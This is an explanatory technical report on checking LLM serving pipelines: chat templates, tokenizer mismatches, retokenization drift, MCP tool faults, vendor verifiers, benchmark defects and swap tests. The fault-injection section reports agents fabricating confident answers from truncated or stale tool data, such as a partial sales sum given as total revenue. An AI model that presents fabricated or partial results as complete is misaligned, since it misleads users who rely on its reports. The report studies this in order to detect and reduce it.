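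The chat template puts an opening marker, the role and a line break before each message, and a closing marker and a line break after it. Because the message list has no system prompt, the template also adds a default one that describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud.

The tokenizer then turns the user's question into seven numbered tokens: "What" (3838), "'s" (594), a space (220), "2" (17), "+" (10), "2" (17) and "?" (30). The markers that open and close each message have reserved numbers, 151644 and 151645. The whole conversation takes 40 tokens, 21 of which encode the system message that nobody typed.

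To request a new answer, the harness has the template end the prompt with the opening of an assistant turn, which the model completes. Tool results need similar framing. If the model calls a calculator that returns "4", Qwen2.5's template wraps the result in a user turn and opens the assistant's next turn. This adds 18 tokens, only one of which is the "4".

### Comparing the output with the reference stack

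Engineers can also use golden inputs here, by rendering a few stored conversations on both stacks and comparing the texts character by character, including spaces. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* documents templates whose spacing differs between versions. The first version has spaces on both sides of its instruction markers, later versions drop some of them, and the version for the Mistral Nemo model has none. Users of the first releases got better results after adjusting the spaces themselves. The default position of the system prompt also moved between versions, from the first user message to the last.

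Two stacks can produce the same text but pass different token IDs to the model. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* reports that the company's own library encodes the word "The" in single quotation marks as a start marker and three tokens. The Transformers version of the same tokenizer produced a start marker and four tokens, because a wrong splitting pattern divided "The" into "T" and "he". Mistral AI found a discrepancy in less than 1% of tokens, so a handful of golden conversations could easily miss this fault, and a comparison of token IDs needs long and varied text.

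Some developers had fine-tuned the model with the faulty tokenizer before the repair. Mistral AI told them that further training should reduce the effect but might not fully restore performance. For those fine-tuned models, the corrected tokenizer differs from the one used in fine-tuning. The right reference is therefore the tokenizer that a model's weights were trained with, even if it has a known bug.

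To make the comparison, an engineer needs the token IDs that the deployed model received. vLLM, open-source software for serving language models, can return them. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, versions from 0.10.2 onward include the exact token IDs of the prompt and the reply if the caller asks for them. A customer whose provider returns only text can't run this check.

Golden conversations should also include awkward cases, since a plain greeting exercises very little of a template. *Contract tests for tool-calling chat templates* checks whether rendering preserves function names, arguments, parallel calls and tool responses, and whether equivalent ways of writing a message give equivalent results. The tests load the tokenizer but not the model weights. On 19 August 2026, they loaded templates from 18 of 20 model repositories and recorded nine failures of required checks.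 A failure means that a template broke a documented input rule, but it doesn't show how much worse the model's answers become.

The same tool records a hash of each template and the exact revision of its repository. A model's name alone doesn't identify which template was used. According to vLLM, a single Llama model can work with several templates in vLLM's software and another in Hugging Face's, so two providers can truthfully report the same model but send it different text.

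Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these comparisons. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without their chat templates, and every model was less accurate with its template. An engineer who judged only by these scores would conclude that the templates were broken. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that switching the template on or off also changes how a model refers to itself, so a team that removes a template to gain a few points in mathematics may be changing behaviour that it has not measured.

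### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such faults, found while debugging Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. An engineer ran Moonshot AI's tool-calling test of about 4,000 requests on vLLM and compared the results with those from Moonshot AI's own service.

| | Moonshot AI's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed validation | 0 | 30 | 318 |
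| Successful calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

For most of the missing calls, the model continued the conversation in plain text where it should have called a tool, and the request ended without an error. The same number of requests, 3,997, ran to completion in the first test and after the repair, so a monitor that checked only for failed requests would have reported a 99.9% success rate both times.

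The engineer built the prompt by calling the template function of Kimi's tokenizer directly, outside the server, and sent the resulting text to a lower-level vLLM endpoint that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights had not changed and vLLM was still running them, so the fault had to lie in the steps that the ordinary endpoint performs around the model. The lower-level endpoint also skips the parsing of tool calls, so this experiment didn't by itself rule out the parser. The engineer ruled it out by inspecting the server's version of the prompt, which stopped right after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

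The marker was missing because of a mismatch between two reasonable pieces of code. Kimi's template function accepted the option that adds the marker only through a catch-all parameter. For security, vLLM passes a function only the options named in its signature, so it dropped this one without a warning. Moonshot AI fixed the problem by adding the option to the signature, and the engineer proposed that vLLM let standard template options through. Testing either program alone against its own documentation might well have missed the problem.

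A second fault affected conversations that contained earlier tool calls. The text field of a tool-call message is often empty because the assistant wrote nothing besides the call. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item, its standard internal format. Kimi's template could handle only plain text, so it wrote the list into the prompt literally, as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. Moonshot AI changed the template to accept both forms. A golden conversation with one earlier tool call and an empty text field would have revealed this fault before release.

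The third fault was in the parser that extracts tool calls from the reply. Kimi's documentation requires each call to have a name such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". The parser discarded these otherwise valid calls because they had no full stop. Moonshot AI's engineers explained that the model tends to copy the style of names in the conversation history, which may come from another system. Their own service renames old calls before the model receives them. The parser is part of the serving stack, but the input was part of the cause, and fixing the first two faults also made the incorrect names much rarer.

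The table in vLLM's post lists 1,007 successful calls and 318 validation errors after the repairs, but the text gives 971 and 316, with no explanation for the difference. By either count, successful calls rose more than fourfold.

The engineer traced the remaining 300 or so errors to the model itself, which sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot AI's service prevents these errors with a component called the Enforcer, which constrains generation so that the model can name only tools in the current request. The developer's score of zero validation errors therefore measures the model and the Enforcer together. An engineer who took it as a measure of the model alone would keep looking for a pipeline fault to explain the remaining errors. To validate the model by itself, an evaluator needs a reference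 stack with such safeguards switched off, or at least a list of those in use.

The post advises users to check that their copy of Kimi K2 has a template newer than a particular revision. Copies from before and after that revision have the same name.

Moonshot AI has since replaced the text template. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, a Python program builds the token sequence directly from the messages. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes versions of that program in vLLM's Python and Rust front ends, so several versions now have to match. vLLM can also restrict tool calls during generation. According to the documentation in *kimi k3 tool parser*, this setting is on by default but applies only when a request demands a tool call or a tool is marked as strict. The undeclared-tool fault could therefore appear in one product and not in another that uses the same weights.

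### Retokenization drift

In an agent, the serving stack also decodes the model's tokens into text, a parser turns the text into a structured message, and the template and tokenizer turn that message back into tokens for the next step. *Retokenization drift* is any difference between the tokens the model generated and the tokens it receives back.

Some drift changes the tokens but not the text. In vLLM's example, a model generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer may split the finished word into "HAV" and "ING".

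Other drift changes the text. *No Token Left Behind* (2026), from LMSYS, the research group behind the serving engine SGLang, describes a tool call that the model wrote without spaces and the template wrote back with a space after every comma and colon. In Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), a parser read "false" as a Python value, and the next prompt contained "False". According to vLLM, some parsers also repair invalid JSON, so the history shows a correct call where the model made a mistake.

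Chat templates can also remove whole passages. The default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove the assistant's reasoning from before the last user message, on the assumption that a new user message starts a new question. But some agent harnesses deliver terminal output as a user message, so after each command the template removes the reasoning that led to it.

During use, the model continues from a history that differs from what it wrote. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable, but the trainer may adjust the probability of tokens the model never chose. A log that stores only the conversation's text can hide both problems.

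Low cache reuse on the server is a warning sign that is easy to check. Servers save their computation for a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with the same tokens. In a healthy agent run, the reused share of each prompt should rise towards 100%. Gupta and colleagues discovered the gpt-oss parsing fault because this share repeatedly fell to zero mid-run, which meant that the returned history no longer matched what the server had stored.

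### Token in, token out

The remedy is to keep the original numbers. Under the *token-in, token-out* rule, each prompt must begin with exactly the tokens of the previous prompt and reply:

prompt(t+1) = prompt(t) + reply(t) + new(t+1)

Here "+" joins lists of token IDs, and new(t+1) holds what the environment has added, such as a tool result and its framing. Hugging Face sums this up by telling programmers never to re-encode tokens they have decoded. The program still decodes each reply to check for a tool call, but it uses that text only to run the tool.

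The program can find the tokens that a tool result adds by rendering a dummy conversation with and without the result and keeping the difference. This works only if adding the result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and 18 passed. Qwen3 failed because its template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's message only when that message comes last, so the block disappears once a tool result follows. Changing one line of the template fixed the problem.

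Prime Intellect used a similar subtraction and gave it up. Some templates rejected the dummy conversation with an error, while others returned tokens that looked plausible but were wrong. The company now writes a separate conversion program for each model family and tests it by rendering a message with text, reasoning and a tool call, parsing the result, and checking that the parsed message matches the original. Hugging Face objects that every new model then needs more handwritten code. The subtraction seems sufficient where a template passes the test and the developer controls the server, since the test takes only milliseconds.

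After each run, LMSYS also compares the stored tokens with a fresh rendering of the whole conversation. Comparing token numbers directly would flag harmless differences, such as the two ways of splitting "HAVING", so the program first confirms that the markers match, then compares the text between them. A mismatch in a user message or a tool result indicates a bug. Mismatches in the model's own replies are unavoidable, and the program only logs them. This comparison suits training, but it would miss the fault in Mistral AI's tokenizer, which changed the token numbers but not the text.

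The rule also has to apply when the system sends the history to the model. Some systems let the server re-encode the history and put the saved tokens back afterwards. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that this pairs the next reply with a prompt the model never received. Many coding agents deliberately break the rule by replacing old turns with a summary when the conversation grows too long. Hugging Face advises treating everything up to the last such rewrite as a given prompt and training only on what follows.

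A developer can follow the rule in training and still create a mismatch at inference. LMSYS supplies modified templates that preserve reasoning from earlier turns during training. If the public template for the same model removes that reasoning, the model will receive conversation histories unlike those in that training. Both templates then belong in the version record.

The amount of harm drift causes is less clear than the engineering posts suggest. Hugging Face warns that drift makes the training signal "completely unreliable". In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured the kind of drift that leaves the text intact. They decoded and re-encoded 2,048 replies from each of four models in three settings. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics, the tokens changed in up to 5.2% of replies. In every other setting the share was at most 0.39%,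 and the altered tokens never exceeded 0.08% of the total.

They then split tokens on purpose to test how sensitive training is to the splits. Splitting about one token in 25, roughly fifty times the highest natural rate, changed a training update 0.556 times as much as switching to a different batch of data. In a longer experiment, they split a tenth of the tokens. The model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs of runs, but its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. The effect is probably small at natural rates, although the experiments used single replies, not long agent runs.

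Drift that changes the text may well be a larger problem than drift that changes only the tokens. In cases Dong and Qin constructed to test this, reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. In the two cases where the text stayed the same, the tokens did too. The cases are too few and too artificial to give a rate.

### How much unusual divisions matter

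Models can read text that is split into tokens in ways that did not occur in their training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions tokenized canonically, split at random into smaller tokens, and split into single characters. The table shows the average share of its performance with canonical tokenization that each model kept under the other two.

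| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

This tolerance makes tokenizer faults harder to find. A Qwen model with a badly broken tokenizer might lose only a few points and look like a slightly weaker model, and the effect of a fault in 1% of tokens could be indistinguishable from noise. The losses also vary by task. With text split into tokens at random, Qwen lost 0.8 points on one reading test and 16.8 on a test of what pronouns refer to.

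The canonical tokenization may not be the best one for every task. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, the way people write thousands, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. A deployer who changes the tokenization to improve arithmetic has a new configuration to test.

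The tolerance comes from instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests. When a question was split into single characters, models without this training often recognised the topic but answered in misspelled nonsense. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the unusual split as a series of spelling mistakes, and that a model trained only to continue text then imitates them.

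Averages over whole benchmarks also hide the effect of a single split. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested a version of OLMo-2 without instruction tuning on twenty sentences. They split one token at a time, at all 526 positions where the vocabulary allowed it, and measured how the probability of a fixed continuation changed. The median split made the continuation about 10% less probable, and 39.2% of splits made it more probable. The worst split made it about 56 times less probable. Among the splits that lowered the probability, the most harmful tenth accounted for a third of the total drop in log-probability.

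Wolf and colleagues added up to twenty splits to each sentence, one at a time. The continuation became harder to predict in every sentence tested, but at very different rates. Differences between sentences explained 43% of the variation, while the general rise with the number of splits explained 36%. A good average score with an altered tokenizer is therefore weak evidence about any particular prompt, and comparing token numbers with those from the reference stack takes less work and is more informative. The same applies to safety behaviour, because dividing identical text into different tokens can change whether a model refuses a request.

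## Checking tool interfaces, model serving and test environments

If a tool returns a wrong result, a correct template and tokenizer will still pass it accurately to the model. Engineers who validate an agent therefore also need to check its tools, which supply much of its input, and the serving stack that runs the model. In a test, they also need to check the environment and the grading code.

### What a tool interface promises

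Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and the harness calls them when the model outputs a request. Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a server publishes each tool's name and an input schema, which lists the arguments and their types. If it also publishes an output schema, its structured results must conform to that schema.

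The specification separates two kinds of error. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error. A failure inside a tool, such as a flight search for a date in the past, produces an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. The harness should show the model that explanation so that it can correct the call, but it need not show protocol errors. If a server returns the wrong kind of error, the model may get no explanation of what went wrong.

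An output schema, like a schema for a customer table, can miss a change of units. In the specification's sample weather tool, the temperature only has to be a number, and Celsius appears only in the description, so a Fahrenheit reading of 72 still conforms to the schema.

Real servers violate even the requirements that a program can check. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, analysed 833 discussions of confirmed faults, found by searching 473 GitHub projects. One tool omitted fields that its own output schema required, and returned empty results for some addresses written with underscores although matching content existed. Another returned a notebook's source code with one character per line. Some servers reported success after the tool had failed. In a survey of 55 server developers, respondents had encountered an average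 of 20 of the study's 27 subcategories of fault, though fewer than 5% of those invited replied.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) collected 3,282 bug reports from MCP server projects, and only 407 of them concerned MCP. A tool therefore needs the same tests as any other program, as well as tests of its interface.

### Testing the tool without the model

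To test a tool by itself, an engineer can send it recorded calls and compare the replies with stored ones. This applies the golden-input method to the next stage. The recordings should include calls that ought to fail, such as one with a missing argument, to confirm that each produces the right kind of error. If a tool reads live data, such as the weather, the stored reply soon goes out of date, so the engineer has to run the tool on a fixed copy of the data or check only properties such as the unit and the date.

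According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK tiers*, each official software kit for building servers and clients runs a shared test suite and publishes the results. Passing shows that a kit handles messages correctly, but a tool built with it can still return the wrong customer's record.

### Injecting faulty results

Recordings can also isolate the agent from its tools. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) runs an agent once with working tools and stores every response. It then repeats the run, answering matching calls from the store but changing only one response. If the agent behaves differently from that point on, the changed response is the likely cause. Calls that are not in the store go to the live tool, so differences after such a call are harder to interpret.

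Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. On average, the agents passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios for each type of execution failure, such as a timeout or a refused permission. For stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, the averages were 4.2 to 5.2. When the researchers replaced a current figure for India's population with the 2011 census figure, three of the five agents presented the old number as current.

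Retrying failed calls raised the weakest agent's pass rate on timeouts from 30% to 100%. Its pass rate on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 with every remedy the researchers tried, presumably because a tool that holds an old value returns the same value when called again. The researchers wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and treat this weakness on stale data as a hypothesis.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic mix of faults, derived from 57,240 discussions in MCP projects. About 70% of the failures in those discussions were explicit error messages. The researchers placed a program between the harness and the tool server to inject faults in these proportions. The agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a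 share of its score than one with 20 billion. As a control, the researchers ran the program without injecting faults and found no significant difference from runs without the program.

The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 reflects more than poor handling. About 91% of the injected faults were permanent, meaning they recurred on every later matching call. An agent that cannot get the data can at best say so, and will still score badly on task completion.

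In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded honest failures separately from confident wrong answers. They ran four agents 2,100 times with faults assigned to their tools. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs ended with the correct answer and 6% to 26% with a fabricated one. The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did.

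| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once.

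The model may not be at fault in the sales example. If nothing in the result showed that rows were missing, a careful accountant might have made the same mistake. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same wrong outcome even though only one of the agents received evidence contradicting the fault. The 2011 census result included its year, so those three agents had the evidence and ignored it. When an agent has no such evidence, blaming the tool seems fairer, and the fix is to make the tool report how many rows it left out.

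An engineer also needs to confirm that an injected fault took effect. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault meant to degrade the data changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Iannillo and colleagues found 55 such fault-free runs among 450, and leaving them out raised the average loss in task score from 60% to 67%.

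Kaynar and colleagues reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% by adding a monitor. A stronger model checked for errors during the run, and ordinary code compared the values in the final answer with the tool outputs. An earlier version that only used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The code would presumably still accept a wrong total if it was summed correctly from truncated rows.

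### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI built the Kimi Vendor Verifier to check the serving stack by comparing other companies' services with Moonshot's own. The Kimi post lists six checks.

| Check | What it tests | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the server enforces fixed sampling settings | Wrong settings accepted without an error |
| OCRBench | Reading text in pictures, in about five minutes | A broken path for image input |
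| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied pictures | Wrong image preprocessing |
| AIME2025 | Mathematics problems with long answers | Errors in stored computation, or accuracy lost to lower numerical precision |
| K2VV ToolCall | When and how the model calls tools | Missing, unnecessary or malformed calls |
| SWE-Bench | Complete software repairs by an agent | Faults that build up over a long run |

All pre-verification tests must pass before the benchmarks start. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a version for a general testing toolkit, asks the model to say "OK" and tests one setting per request. The server should accept the default value and reject any other. For non-default values, only an explicit rejection counts as a success, so a provider can't pass by timing out. The test costs almost nothing, but a server that accepts a temperature of 1.0 could still apply a different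 one.

For the picture and mathematics benchmarks, a provider compares its results with Moonshot AI's scores for Kimi K2.6, which were 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME2025. The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 processors each, or about 240 processor-hours. That is practical before a release but too slow for every small change to a server. Moonshot AI has not published the SWE-Bench check because it depends on the company's own test environment.

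### Two measures of tool calling

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the earlier tool that exposed the template faults in vLLM, defines the tool-call measures. It sends the same 4,000 requests to a provider and to Moonshot AI's own service, the reference. *Trigger similarity* measures how well the two agree on when to call a tool:

precision = requests where both call a tool / requests where the provider calls a tool

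recall = requests where both call a tool / requests where the reference calls a tool

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Schema accuracy* measures whether the provider's calls have the right format:

schema accuracy = provider's calls that fit the tool's schema / all of the provider's calls

Suppose that out of 100 requests, the reference calls a tool on 40 and the provider calls one on 36, and that 30 of these requests are the same. Precision is 30/36, or 0.83, and recall is 30/40, or 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.79. If 33 of the provider's 36 calls fit the schema, its schema accuracy is 0.92. The two services disagree on 16 requests, which can't be seen by comparing only the totals of 40 and 36.

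Whether 0.79 is good enough depends on the model. Language models generate tokens partly at random, so even the official service does not perfectly reproduce its own results. In repeated runs, its average F1 was 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 84% for an earlier model, K2 0905. Moonshot AI set the acceptance thresholds slightly lower, at 73% and 80%. The provider in the example would pass for K2 Thinking and narrowly fail for K2 0905. A small serving fault could also go unnoticed because of this randomness.

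The two measures can point to different faults. In the November 2025 results for K2 0905, every tool call from the provider Groq fitted its schema, but the F1 was only 69.52%. The provider Together passed the F1 threshold, but only 71.96% of its calls fitted the schema. Perfect schema accuracy may also be due more to a safeguard like Moonshot AI's Enforcer than to the model. The company advises providers to add such a safeguard.

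Neither measure checks whether a call makes sense. If the reference searches for train times and the provider's model searches for hotels, the two still agree perfectly on when to call a tool. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* keeps the reference's full calls in its copy of the data so that later measures can compare the content of the calls.

A low score also doesn't show whether the model or the software around it failed, but reading the raw responses often settles this. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) sorts failures on Dynamo, the company's serving software, by what the response contains. If the text includes a tool call in the model's own markup, the model made the call and the parser missed it. With Kimi K2.6, 22 of 36 test requests failed, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of those failures to Dynamo, including three timeouts. In a later development version, only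 two failed, both because the model asked for clarification when it should have started a search. NVIDIA is judging its own product and groups unclear cases with the failures it attributes to the model or the underlying engine, so the split may favour Dynamo somewhat.

### The same weights at different providers

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, tested how much the choice of provider affects a model's score. It ran five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, changing only the provider and averaging four runs for each pairing of model and provider. Scores differed between providers for every model, and the differences were noticeably worse for the newer GLM-4.6 than for the established Qwen3.

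Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, sometimes because they enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. Others refused requests that arrived too quickly (rate limiting). Amazon's service did not receive the correct setting for how long gpt-oss should reason from OpenRouter, which relayed the requests, so the model performed equally well at the low, medium and high settings. Like Kimi's missing marker, this fault arose where one program passed information to another.

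Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and deliberately scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a model gets 80% of its questions right but the provider blocks a tenth of the requests, this method gives a score of 72%. That score fairly describes the service a customer gets but understates how well the provider runs the model. For its public results, Epoch AI normally repeats the test until no request errors remain.

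An evaluator could report the error rate separately from the accuracy on answered questions, but excluding every error would be misleading. A rate limit blocks easy and hard questions alike, whereas a length limit mostly cuts off answers that need long reasoning. Dropping the cut-off answers leaves an easier set of questions, which makes the provider look better than it is.

The harness can matter as much as the provider. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In contrast, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond across different prompts and temperatures, which is within the noise for such a small test. Epoch AI recommends one standard harness for comparing models and the leading commercial products for measuring a model's best performance. A score from the standard harness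 could therefore be far below what the same weights can achieve in a product.

### Defects in the test itself

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, although the benchmark had gone through human review and tests for exploitable tasks before its release. In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the grading code disagreed. For example, one task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but the grader also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. In 29%, the environment was at fault, often because it allowed too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one defect.

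AI agents gathered complaints and records of past runs, then proposed repairs, and human maintainers decided which to accept. The simplest check was to run each task's reference solution. If a correct solution fails, the task or its environment is broken, regardless of model scores. This check can't detect a wrong reference answer, because the solution still passes the grader. When Buchanan and colleagues tried the method on 34 tasks from another collection, human reviewers found one wrong reference answer that it had missed.

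The repaired version, 2.1, raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but hardly changed their ranking. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places.

The repair therefore did not overturn claims that one agent is much better than another, but it often changed estimates of how many tasks an agent can do. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any agent that solves 60% of the tasks. An agent that scored 52% on the old version might score 64% on the new one and cross the threshold without any change to its weights. Comparisons between agents with similar scores are also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, for example, gained more than the general trend and climbed three places. The high correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the 19 agents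 varied so widely in ability that their ranking was unlikely to change much.

Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs helped strong agents most. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. A benchmark with faulty hard tasks therefore tends to underestimate the most capable systems, which is a serious problem if it is meant to warn of dangerous abilities.

Time limits had a similar effect. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended because time ran out. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 30 points higher. These gaps arose mostly because Terminus-2 was slower. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap for GPT-5.4 disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points.

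For version 2.1, the maintainers found limits that were too tight and raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. That ensures that a known solution can finish, but an agent that has to find one may need much longer. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead ran agents on the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its limit on output length, which the maintainers had not set to the maximum.

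The long limit makes the test a better measure of what a model can eventually do, but a worse guide to how it will perform in a product that stops after ten minutes. Evaluators therefore need to report the limit with the score. Terminal-Bench now reflects changes to the limit in its version numbers. A change to the first number means agents must rerun the tasks, a change to the second means existing runs must be regraded, and a change to the third leaves old results valid. New time limits change the first number, so nobody should compare a score from version 3.0 with one from 4.0 without rerunning the agent.

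## Finding the faulty part after a failure

When several parts could have caused a failure, the most direct way to find the faulty one is a *swap test*, which means rerunning the failing case with one part replaced by a version known to work. If the failure disappears and nothing else changed between the two runs, the replaced part contributed to it. Much of the work therefore comes before the first swap, in making sure that nothing else will change.

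### Reproducing the failure

The engineer saves the original request with every retrieved document and tool result, then records the sampling settings and the versions of the weights, tokenizer, template, server, harness and grading code. Reruns should use the saved copies instead of live sources, since a web page could change between runs. The engineer then reruns the system unchanged to confirm that the failure still occurs. This control run is the baseline for every later swap.

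Copies restored from a saved state can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a test environment at 24 points partway through its tasks and restored each one five times. The environment's tools failed at random, and a fixed script, not a model, chose the actions. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tools' failure rate was 5%, and at 20 of them when it was 20%. The snapshots did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments in the copies than in the original run. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so comparing grades would have missed the problem.

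The test itself also needs a control. A correct reference solution should pass, as in the audit of Terminal-Bench, and an empty submission should fail. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tried both on five software repair tasks. The grader passed every reference solution and rejected every empty submission. Five tasks is a small sample, but the check takes little effort and would expose a grader that accepts anything.

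The engineer can look for the first stage at which the recorded values differ from those of the reference stack, using both the failing input and some golden inputs. If everything matches up to the model's input numbers, the engineer can then send those numbers to the model on the reference serving stack. If the answer is correct, the deployed serving stack is the likely cause. If it is wrong, the remaining possible causes are the model, something the two stacks share, such as a template with the same mistake in both, and a population change, which comparing software will not reveal.

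### How many runs are enough

When outputs vary by chance, one run before a swap and one after it prove very little. If a prompt fails with probability p, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, an engineer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same number is useful for checking a repair, because 29 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, though they don't rule out a rate of 5%. Comparing two versions can take many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 60% on one prompt, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an engineer needs about 32 runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs of each.

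With a whole test set, the engineer should run both versions on the same tasks and count the tasks that only one version gets right. In an invented test of 500 tasks, the old pipeline gets 460 right and the new one gets 440. Both are right on 425 and both are wrong on 25, so only the old pipeline is right on 35 and only the new one is right on 15. If the swap made no difference, each of these 50 tasks would be equally likely to favor either pipeline. McNemar's test calculates how often 50 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 15, which is about 0.7% of the time. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give about 3.5%, which is much weaker evidence from the same data.

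Two methods can find the same number of errors but different ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tried to locate errors in agents' runs with GPT-4.1 and with a simple classifier that used only the words of one turn at a time. Each method found 82 of 163 errors, but they had only 36 in common.

Several runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. With n tasks and R runs of each,

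variance of the average difference = (variation between tasks + variation between runs / R) / n

Extra runs reduce only the second term, so after a few repeats, adding tasks usually helps more. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) crossed four agent harnesses with four models and ran every task four times. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the tasks 2,000 times, keeping each task's runs together. Treating four runs of one task as four tasks would generally have made the intervals too narrow.

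### Two changes that fail together

In a hypothetical example, a company releases a new input pipeline and a new model on the same day, and its system's score on a fixed test falls from 92% to 70%. The engineers still have the old versions, so they test all four combinations of pipeline and model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old pipeline | 92% | 90% |
| New pipeline | 88% | 70% |

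Changing only the pipeline costs 4 points, and changing only the model costs 2. Single swaps therefore explain 6 points of a 22-point drop. The other 16 points are the *interaction*, the part of the drop that appears only when both changes are present:

interaction = 70 − 88 − 90 + 92 = −16

For example, the new pipeline might delete the model's earlier reasoning to save space. If the old model hardly used that text and the new model relies on it, the new pipeline will work well with the old model, and the new model will work well with the old pipeline.

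How much of the loss engineers attribute to each part depends on which one they swap first. If they start from the old system and change the pipeline first, the pipeline accounts for 4 points of the loss and the model for 18. If they change the model first, the model accounts for 2 points and the pipeline for 20. The total is 22 points either way, so the model's developers and the pipeline's maintainers could each blame the other with accurate numbers.

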